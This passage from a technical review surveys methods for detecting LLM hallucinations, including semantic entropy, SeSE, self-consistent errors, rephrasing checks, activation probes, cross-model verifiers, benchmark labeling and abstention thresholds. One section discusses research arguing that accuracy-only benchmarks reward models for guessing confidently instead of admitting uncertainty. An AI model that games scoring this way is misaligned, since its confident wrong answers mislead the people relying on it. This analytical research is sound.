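If all similarities are 0 or 1 and the answers form separate groups, U is the number of groups. With partial similarities, U can fall between whole numbers. It was slightly above 2 for a question about which band two members of Pink Floyd played in, and almost 6 for one about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier.

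Checking whether answers entail each other worked better than only checking that they didn't contradict each other. When a model was asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, its answers included "a large flock of birds" and soldiers returning from battle. The measure based on contradiction gave a low uncertainty because these answers don't contradict each other. The measure based on entailment gave a high uncertainty because they don't entail each other.

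On trivia questions, keeping only the half of LLaMA 13B's answers with the best degree scores raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. The new measures did better than the 2023 version of semantic entropy in most of the tests, but not on trivia with Llama 2.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, went further by keeping the direction of entailment. Each link from one answer to another has a weight of p_e + p_n/2, where p_e and p_n are the probabilities that the first answer entails the second or is neutral towards it. The program then imagines a random walk that follows stronger links more often, and arranges the answers in a tree of groups within groups. Each group α adds this amount to the score:

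H(α) = −(g_α / vol) log₂(V_α / V_parent)

Here g_α measures how often the walk enters the group from outside, V_α how often it is in the group, and V_parent how often it is in the next larger group. The constant vol is the total weight of the graph. The program searches for the tree with the lowest total, and that total is the SeSE score. Answers that fit inside one another have a lower score than answers that conflict.

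Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with Albert Einstein's birthplace. One model answered "Ulm, Germany" five times, "Baden-Württemberg, Germany" three times and "Germany" twice, all of which are true. Another answered "Ulm, Germany" five times, "Bern, Switzerland" three times and "Vienna, Austria" twice. Semantic entropy was 1.39 bits for the first model and 1.34 for the second, which means the contradictory answers counted as slightly more certain. SeSE was higher for the second model (2.05) than for the first (1.60).

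The table compares the AUROC of the two methods on newer models. The short answers come from five datasets much like those in the *Nature* study. The long texts contain 7,407 claims about subjects with Wikipedia pages. The comparison for these claims is with discrete semantic entropy.

| Model | Task | Semantic entropy | SeSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Short answers | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Short answers | 0.78 | 0.83 |
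| Qwen 3 4B | Short answers | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 30B | Short answers | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claims in long texts | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claims in long texts | 0.84 | 0.86 |

SeSE did better with every model, but nested answers like those about Einstein are probably not the main reason. For both smaller models, the largest gain was on mathematical word problems, from 0.55 to 0.72 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.70 to 0.87 with Qwen 3 4B. The answers to these problems are numbers, which rarely nest the way places do. Some of the gain may instead come from using entailment probabilities rather than the yes-or-no decisions used in semantic entropy.

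More elaborate measures don't always help. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compared ten methods, not including SeSE, and found that two estimates of the number of meanings outperformed many black-box methods that were more complex. One of these two estimates was the fractional count that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2023.

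## Why do consistency checks miss errors that a model repeats, and what helps?

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a consistency check has no disagreement to detect. Semantic entropy is zero, and SelfCheckGPT finds support for the false sentence in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these mistakes self-consistent errors. They measured how common these errors are and whether other kinds of detector catch them more reliably.

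The researchers took a model's answer at temperature 0, then drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. An NLI classifier compared the answers' meanings, as in semantic entropy. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched it in meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

Which errors count as self-consistent depends on the temperature. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 has two possible single-token answers, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The chance that 15 samples all give the first answer is about 21%. At a temperature of 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.988, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to about 83%. Some of these self-consistent errors would therefore vary at a temperature of 1, which SelfCheckGPT and the *Nature* study of semantic entropy used, but right answers would vary more too.

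### Larger models and repeated errors

Tan and colleagues counted varying and self-consistent errors in nine models: five from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from two datasets, TriviaQA for trivia and SciQ for science. Varying errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

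One explanation is that larger models guess less often because they know more, but are just as likely to have learned something false. Another is that larger models correct some of the errors that smaller models repeat, but repeat a single wrong answer to some questions that smaller models answered inconsistently. The totals fit both explanations. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

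If the trend holds, consistency checks will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. The next table shows a simplified example with 1,000 answers from each of two models. The example assumes that every right answer is stable and that the check flags every error that varies.

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 850 |
| Varying errors | 200 | 50 |
| Self-consistent errors | 100 | 100 |
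| Share of errors that the check catches | 67% | 33% |
| Share of all answers that are wrong | 30% | 15% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 12.5% | 10.5% |

The check lowers the error rate by 17.5 percentage points with the weaker model, but by only 4.5 with the better one. A user of the better model still sees slightly fewer wrong answers, but almost all of the improvement comes from the model rather than the check. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because the remaining errors are the same from sample to sample.

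### How other detectors do

Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built one test set in which all the errors were self-consistent and another in which all the errors varied, with equal numbers of errors and right answers. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the four models and two datasets.

| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
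|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from how the researchers selected the errors. They can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of 0 and a share q of right answers has a higher entropy, the AUROC is (1 − q)/2, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.46 would then mean that 8% of right answers varied.

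The results for the other methods are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't guarantee that they fail. Token probabilities do little better than guessing, which makes sense because a model that repeats an answer usually gives it a high probability. The probes lose accuracy but still work fairly well, so a model's activations can contain some sign of an error that its answers don't show. However, the probes must be trained on questions with known answers, and they do worse on a dataset they weren't trained on.

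### Agreement is not the same as being right

On hard questions, consistent answers can be wrong very often. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed the work of 53 graduate students who had sampled GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

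The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in only 62% of cases, and was wrong in 36% of those cases. GPT-4.1 was more consistent, but the two models were about equally accurate overall, at 48% and 52%. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent at the same accuracy.

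Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem. A model that tends to pick option B when uncertain will answer consistently even if it has no information about the subject. Ding shuffled the options and found that some of the apparent confidence depended on their position.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* examines the same gap through prompt multiplicity, its term for when small changes to a prompt alter a model's answers to individual questions but leave its overall accuracy about the same. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both got about 35% of questions right. Reordering the options changed Llama 2's answers to 61% of the questions, but Llama 3's answers to only 31%.

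The researchers counted an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt gave the same result at least 80% of the time. Most errors on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, were stable, while errors on Med-HALT were much more random. Some stable errors could be dangerous. When asked about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct repeatedly chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy.

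The study concludes that hallucination detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. For each of 16 models, the researchers averaged each detector's scores separately for right, wrong, stable and unstable answers. They then compared the averages for right and wrong answers, and for stable and unstable ones. Four detectors on three benchmarks gave 12 tests for each comparison. Scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 tests, and between right and wrong answers in 6.

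The conclusion fits TruthfulQA, where none of the four detectors separated right from wrong answers, but it is too strong for the other two benchmarks, where six of the eight tests found a difference. This pattern would be expected if consistency is a useful proxy for correctness only where errors tend to vary. The tests also compare only averages, so they can't show how well a detector works on single answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the scores may be more predictive than the tests show.

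Choosing a more consistent model isn't a safe solution either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten leading models to produce something and then judge it. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, then answer the rewritten question. The researchers compared the results with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

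Models that agreed with their own earlier output more often also repeated more mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on a medical exam. In the study, a consistency score 0.2 higher (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma because consistency also makes a model convenient to use in automated systems.

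This finding is weaker evidence about repeated sampling than Tan's. It is based on agreement between two different tasks, and a model that approves of whatever it wrote would count as consistent. The pattern also appears only when different models are compared. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict how many mistakes the model made about that concept. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the result.

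### Why would a model repeat an error?

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases that models acquire in later training, but they tested neither idea.

The first explanation, that models learn these errors from their training text, is plausible. A model that learns to predict text will also learn popular myths, and Kalai and colleagues point out that any large body of training text contains errors and half-truths. The repeated errors on TruthfulQA fit this explanation, but the benchmark uses questions chosen to bring out misconceptions, so it can't show how many repeated errors have this cause. A strong association in the training text, like the one between Barack Obama and Chicago, can also mislead a model even if the text contains no false statement.

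*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) provides more direct evidence about later training. Liu drew ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and counted how often all ten fell into one group. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. In a separate series of models, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example replies, and 4.0% after training on preferences between replies.

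The size of this effect varies greatly. The trained version of Tülu 3, which went through a different series of steps, gave ten equivalent answers on only 0.5% of questions. The share also depends on how answers are grouped. In Liu's main test of a trained model, it was 40% when a program grouped answers by shared word pairs and 79% when it compared vectors that represent their meaning. The study counts all repeated answers, right or wrong. It shows that later training can make a model's answers more alike, which would hide some errors from a consistency check, but it doesn't show that the training creates the errors.

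Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training or size can't explain the results. For each problem, the study took the n wrong answers among eight samples and calculated the chance that two of them match:

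C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n_a is the number of times the model gave the wrong answer a. If a model gives four wrong answers, three of them "12" and one "15", C is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5.

Reasoning raised average C in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, typically by about 0.13. For the smaller model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Since the reasoning mode made fewer errors, the two averages covered different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. C rose in all nine cases with enough of these problems to compare.

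Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. The models therefore made fewer errors, but the remaining errors were more alike, much as in the example with 1,000 answers. This is the best-controlled evidence for any of the proposed causes, but it comes from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so it may not apply to recalling a birthplace or a date.

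### Rephrasing the question

A model that repeats an error may answer correctly when the question is worded differently. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether 3691 is a prime number. It is, but the model answered no every time. In two answers it said that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, and in another by 7 and 19. The model answered yes when it was asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and itself.

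SAC3 turns this into a check by having the model write ten rephrased questions and confirm that each means the same as the original. The model answers each rephrased question once, then judges whether each new question-and-answer pair means the same as the original pair. The comparison has to include the questions because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors besides 1 and itself?" The score is the share of new pairs that don't match the original.

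The researchers compared this method with drawing ten more answers to the original question, using 500 questions about prime numbers and 500 about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college. On balanced sets of right and wrong answers, the method raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994 for the prime numbers and from 0.561 to 0.997 for the senators.

These near-perfect scores are weak evidence that rephrasing helps. Every number in the first set was prime, so the right answer was always yes, and for the senators it was always no. A model that answered yes to every rephrased question about primes would get a perfect score. The test would have needed numbers that aren't prime to rule this out. The researchers had also written the wrong answers themselves.

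Two sets of open questions, with 250 examples each, are a better guide because GPT-3.5 produced the answers and people checked them. Rephrasing raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA, which has multi-step questions, and from 0.705 to 0.772 on NQ Open, which has questions from Google searches. Most of the gain came from the first five rephrasings.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how many errors depend on the wording. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then tried again with paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, none of which added hints. In 62% of the errors, which the researchers call "semantic illusions", at least one version of the question led to the right answer. Another 36% stayed wrong in every version. In the remaining 2%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed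 uncertainty at least once.

(The study calls errors that persist in every version "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite.)

For a typical error of this kind, only 17% of paraphrases led Gemma to the right answer, and only 13% did so for Llama, so rephrasing can't be expected to correct 62% of errors. At a rate of 13%, ten paraphrases would include at least one right answer about three-quarters of the time, but a majority vote would almost never choose it. A few of the right answers could also be lucky guesses. The study sorted all errors, including those that vary when a model is asked the same question again, so rephrasing could expose a much smaller share of self-consistent errors.

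Rephrasing is more useful for diagnosis. If any wording gets a right answer, the model can produce the fact, and better prompting may be enough. Otherwise, the model probably needs outside information. Kim and colleagues found that the labels "recoverable" and "persistent" settled after about ten paraphrases. Testing more can change an error from persistent to recoverable but never back, so the 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors about facts the models couldn't produce.

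Letting the model admit uncertainty had a larger effect on the persistent errors. When the researchers instructed it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors that were both persistent and always confident fell from 36% to 4%, while the share with an expression of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. An error counted as uncertain if even one reply among all the versions expressed uncertainty, so a user who asked once might still get a confident wrong answer. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the persistent errors that remained, compared with 36% of the recoverable ones.

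### Looking inside the model

Kim and colleagues found that signals from a model's internal activations detected persistent errors better than the other signals they compared. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, developed a white-box method for detecting these repeated mistakes, which they call stubborn hallucinations. They suspect that a model learns a well-established fact from many different contexts, so its answer doesn't depend on any one pattern, whereas a stubborn error might come from memorising a few rare or noisy examples. The model would be equally confident in both, but small disturbances should affect the error more.

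To test an answer, a program first picks out its main entity, such as the name of a film's director. It then calculates a gradient, g, which describes how the weights in the model's last block would have to change to make that name more likely. Next, it adds random noise to the vectors that represent the question and calculates a new gradient, g′. The score is

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

The first factor is the length of the original gradient. The second is 0 if the noise leaves the gradient's direction unchanged and 1 if the noise turns it by 90 degrees. A high score therefore means the gradient is large and noise easily changes its direction.

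The researchers tested this on questions to which Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B gave highly consistent answers across five samples. The new method's AUROC averaged 0.73 over three datasets, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy still did better than guessing because the answers, though highly consistent, did not always have the same meaning. The new method scored much higher on SQuAD questions, but only slightly higher with Llama 3 8B on questions from Google searches (0.766, compared with 0.761 for discrete semantic entropy).

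These results give some support to the idea that stubborn errors are more fragile than facts, but they don't show that the errors come from memorising noisy examples. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also memorise rare true facts from very few examples, so their method could flag these as false. The method might also miss a widely repeated misconception, which could look as robust as a fact if the model has learned it from many contexts.

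### Asking a second model

A different model may not share the error. Besides rephrasing the question, SAC3 can give both the original and rephrased versions to a second model and compare its answers with the original answer. The full score adds the results:

Z_all = Z_Q + λ(Z_M + Z_QM)

Z_Q is the share of mismatches when the first model answers the rephrased questions. Z_M is the share when the second model answers the original question, and Z_QM is the share when it answers the rephrased ones. λ sets the weight of the second model's two shares, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 by default.

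The benefit depends on the second model's knowledge. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5's answers to the open questions, with either Falcon-7b or Guanaco-33b as the second model.

| Check | HotpotQA | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question to GPT-3.5 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rephrasing for GPT-3.5 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Falcon-7b's answers only | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Guanaco-33b's answers only | 0.880 | 0.727 |
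| Rephrasing plus Guanaco-33b | 0.870 | 0.772 |

On HotpotQA, checking GPT-3.5's answers against Guanaco's worked better than any check that used GPT-3.5 alone. On NQ Open, adding Guanaco to the check that used rephrased questions made no difference, and checking against Falcon's answers worked worse than repeating the question to GPT-3.5. A second model with less knowledge will often disagree when the first is right. On the questions about senators, Guanaco and Falcon often declined to answer, which made them poor at finding the false claims.

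A second model also can't help if it makes the same mistake, but Tan and colleagues found this was uncommon in their test. Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

Other research suggests that models' errors are much more alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

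The two figures measure different things. Suppose Qwen makes 100 self-consistent errors, and Llama is wrong on 20 of those questions and gives the same answer as Qwen on 10 of the 20. The overlap is 10% by Tan's measure, but the models agree on half of the questions that both get wrong. Multiple-choice questions also leave few ways to be wrong, which makes agreement more likely, while Tan's measure counts only errors that Llama repeats consistently. A second model can therefore expose many repeated errors, mainly by getting those questions right. This may become harder if the best models' mistakes keep growing more similar.

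Tan and colleagues used the low overlap to build a cross-model probe, which doesn't need the second model to write an answer. It works as follows:

1. The first model answers the question, and a probe reads its activations and produces an error score, s_M.
2. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer.
3. Another probe reads the verifier's activations at the last token and produces its own error score, s_V.
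4. A program combines the two scores as (1 − λ)s_M + λs_V, using the λ that worked best on a separate set of questions.

For self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the datasets differed. Detection of varying errors also improved, by about 0.03 to 0.04. The verifier reads the text only once, so this method takes much less computation than generating ten more answers.

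Comparing verifiers shows where the improvement comes from. Tan and colleagues tested four on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

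The small verifiers helped a little, and the one from a different family helped slightly more. They presumably contain no more knowledge than Qwen2.5-7B, so they probably help because they make different mistakes. The large verifiers helped more, but with them the first model's activations added almost nothing. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best combination did not use the activations.

SAC3 and the cross-model probe both use knowledge from outside the model they are checking, though neither looks anything up in a database when it runs. The knowledge comes from a second model that has learned from different text, or learned more from the same text, so it acts somewhat like a reference source that can be wrong.

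The cross-model probe is a white-box method because it reads activations, but the verifier's part needs only the verifier's activations and the text of the answer. A developer could train that part to check a closed chatbot, with an open model as the verifier. But anyone who can run Llama 3.1 70B to check Qwen2.5-7B could also ask Llama the question directly, and might well get a better answer.

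## How do the checks compare, and when should a score lead to abstention?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method on their own choice of models and questions. Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet to compare detectors under the same conditions. They ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, covering trivia, summaries, mathematics, code, tool use and other tasks, with answers from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. All the detectors scored the same answers, and those that compare samples used the same five samples per question.

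The table gives the AUROC of eight detectors, averaged over the four models. Verbalised confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. Lexical similarity measures how many words the samples share. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of that verdict. SAPLMA and MIND are classifiers trained on the model's activations.

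| Detector | Access | All tasks | Trivia | TruthfulQA | Tool use | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | Black-box | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Lexical similarity | Black-box | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | Black-box | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | Grey-box | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | Grey-box | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
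| Self-evaluation | Grey-box | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MIND | White-box | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| SAPLMA | White-box | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

More access to the model raised the best result but didn't reliably help. The best black-box method averaged 0.66, the best grey-box method 0.70 and the best white-box method 0.75. But the averages across all methods at each level were 0.64, 0.66 and 0.66, because several white-box methods did badly. One of them, CCS, averaged 0.59, which is worse than asking the model for its confidence.

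The detectors' ranking also depends on the task. On trivia, SelfCheckGPT did almost as well as the trained classifiers, and with Llama 3.1 8B it beat every other detector, with an AUROC of 0.92. It fell far behind the classifiers on TruthfulQA, where models tend to repeat misconceptions. The classifiers had their largest lead on tool use, where the model must choose a tool and write the call in a fixed format. On code, self-evaluation did slightly better than either classifier. No detector averaged an AUROC above 0.66 on summaries, perhaps because a model can depart from the supplied text without any gap in its knowledge.

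Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the *Nature* study, where its AUROC averaged 0.79. Li and colleagues used half as many samples and a different program to group them. They also included tasks with long answers, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems, where two samples rarely entail each other. Semantic entropy's AUROC on mathematics was 0.56. Its overall average is therefore a poor guide to how it handles short factual answers, though SelfCheckGPT beat it on trivia too.

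Seven of the datasets also have results for Llama 3.3 70B. On these, SelfCheckGPT's NLI version averaged 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B but 0.64 with the larger model, while MIND's average rose from 0.76 to 0.80. SelfCheckGPT's result on trivia fell from 0.92 to 0.72. SelfCheckGPT's decline is consistent with larger models repeating more of their remaining errors, although the two models differ in more than size.

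### Reading the benchmark's numbers

Abstentions often counted as correct answers in Brzezinka's study. Li and colleagues avoid this by leaving out every answer in which the model abstained. But their results then cover only questions the model tried to answer, so they don't show how much a detector adds to a model that already declines many questions.

The benchmark also uses the test answers to choose the direction of each detector's score. If a detector rates right answers as riskier than wrong ones, its AUROC is calculated as if its scores were reversed, so no result is below 0.5. This makes weak detectors look better than they are, especially on small datasets. One of the two code datasets has only 33 test answers. By a rough calculation, random scores would average an AUROC of about 0.59 there, so the small differences in the code column mean little.

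The classifiers' lead may come as much from labelled training data as from access to the model's activations. Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA and MIND on labelled answers from the same dataset as the test answers. EigenScore also uses activations, comparing them across several samples, but it needs no labels and averaged only 0.62.

A consistency check might work better than a trained classifier for someone with few labelled answers. In a test of computing time that used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, the classifiers had about 60 labelled answers to learn from. SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.58 and MIND's was 0.63, compared with 0.72 for both on the same datasets and model with the full training data. SelfCheckGPT's NLI version got 0.77. These figures are very uncertain because each dataset had only about 20 test answers.

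In the same test, the checks that sample extra answers were the slowest. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds per 100 examples, and SAPLMA took 4.6, including training but not labelling. Self-evaluation took 174 seconds. SelfCheckGPT, lexical similarity and semantic entropy each took 435 to 444 seconds, almost all of it spent generating the five extra answers. Perplexity was nearly 100 times as fast as these consistency checks and slightly more accurate on average, so it is hard to beat when token probabilities are available.

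### Languages with little training text

Models are less accurate in languages that are rare in their training text, and a hallucination detector might fail in those languages too. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* tested this in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The researchers translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages, and added multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in every language except Urdu. They used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

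On questions about capitals, the models averaged 77% correct in English and only about 26% in Urdu. The AUROC of a classifier trained on activations in each language fell much less, from 0.79 to about 0.70. The researchers suggest that telling right answers from wrong ones is easier than producing an answer in an unfamiliar language.

This robustness is less convincing on the multiple-choice questions. For science and mathematics in Bengali, the model's accuracy fell from 61% to about 42%, and the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.80 to about 0.66. Guessing would give 25% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5, so the model and the detector each lost about half of their lead over guessing. The detector looks more stable than the model in the researchers' comparison because they use percentage drops, 18% for the detector and 31% for the model, which don't account for guessing.

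The classifiers also needed labelled answers in the language they were checking. One version trained only on English answers about capitals had an AUROC about a third lower in Urdu than in English, close to guessing. Training on all five languages largely solved this. The classifiers beat semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT in every language, but they had labels to learn from, and the researchers used the weaker n-gram version of SelfCheckGPT.

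### Who decides that an answer is wrong?

All these comparisons depend on labels that mark each answer right or wrong, and a program usually assigns them. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, which gives a score of 0.29. A common rule counts anything below 0.3 as a hallucination, so this correct answer is labeled wrong. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" scores 0.83 and counts as correct.

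Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared ROUGE with human labels on 200 answers by a Mistral model. The answers that ROUGE flagged were usually wrong, but ROUGE missed many hallucinations. A language model used as a judge matched the human labels much more closely. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the sample doesn't show how often ROUGE errs in ordinary use.

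Random mistakes in the labels would make every detector look worse, but systematic mistakes can make a detector look better. If a labeling rule tends to mark long answers as wrong, a detector whose score rises with length will seem to find hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* argues that ROUGE has made earlier detectors look better than they are.

Language models can be bad judges too if their instructions are unclear. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checking whether the reference supports everything in the answer and checking whether the answer contains anything false. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "Paris, on the Seine", the answer fails the first check because of the extra detail but passes the second.

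A person labeled 900 answers for factual errors, and Cohen's kappa was used to measure how well seven judges agreed with those labels, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa between two people was 0.81. When the instructions asked whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers by one model, for a kappa of 0.02. When told to flag only contradictions and false claims, it reached 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 went only from 0.69 to 0.71, so capable judges can differ in whether they interpret vague instructions as intended. ROUGE reached only 0.40 to 0.48, even with the best possible threshold for each model's answers.

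OpenHalDet gets its labels from GPT-4o-mini, whose instructions are closer to the question about false claims. Valjakka and colleagues didn't test that judge. Small differences between detectors could come from the judge's mistakes.

### From a score to a decision

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, which doesn't settle which ones to withhold. That depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

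p − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a system answer only when it has more than a chance t of being right, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. At 70% it loses 0.2 points on average, and at 75% answering and abstaining score the same on average. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

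By the same arithmetic, a check improves the total score if L times the number of wrong answers it stops is greater than the number of right answers it withholds. The check that Pandey and colleagues added to Apple's on-device model stopped 54 wrong answers and withheld 20 right ones, so it raises the total if the penalty for an error is more than 20/54, or 0.37 points. With a penalty of 3, the total rises from 44 − 177 = −133 to 24 − 15 = 9. With no penalty, it falls from 44 to 24.

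### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Scoring by accuracy sets L to zero, so the threshold is also zero and a model should answer however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this helps explain why hallucinations persist, because developers choose and tune models by their scores on such benchmarks. More knowledge won't remove the incentive to guess because, as they point out, some questions have no answer that a model could find.

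The same four researchers developed the argument in a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority grade answers as simply right or wrong. In their example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, so it scores higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

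They also tested how a simple consistency check performs under accuracy scoring. A model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The next table shows the results on SimpleQA. The shares of wrong answers and the scores with a penalty of 3 are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

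| Model | Right / wrong, no check | Right / wrong, with check | Score if errors cost 3, no check | Score if errors cost 3, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | −0.13 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | −0.92 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | −0.53 | −0.26 |

For three of the models, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. These results are useful because the models are much stronger than those in most of the earlier studies. Still, on 9–20% of the questions, the model judged its two answers consistent and gave a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, only Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly above 0, which is what a system that never answers would score.

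Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of penalizing errors to work from 1970. They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When the question stated that an error would lose as many points as a right answer earns, GPT-5's score under that rule rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the consistency check, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models still answered too readily. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check.

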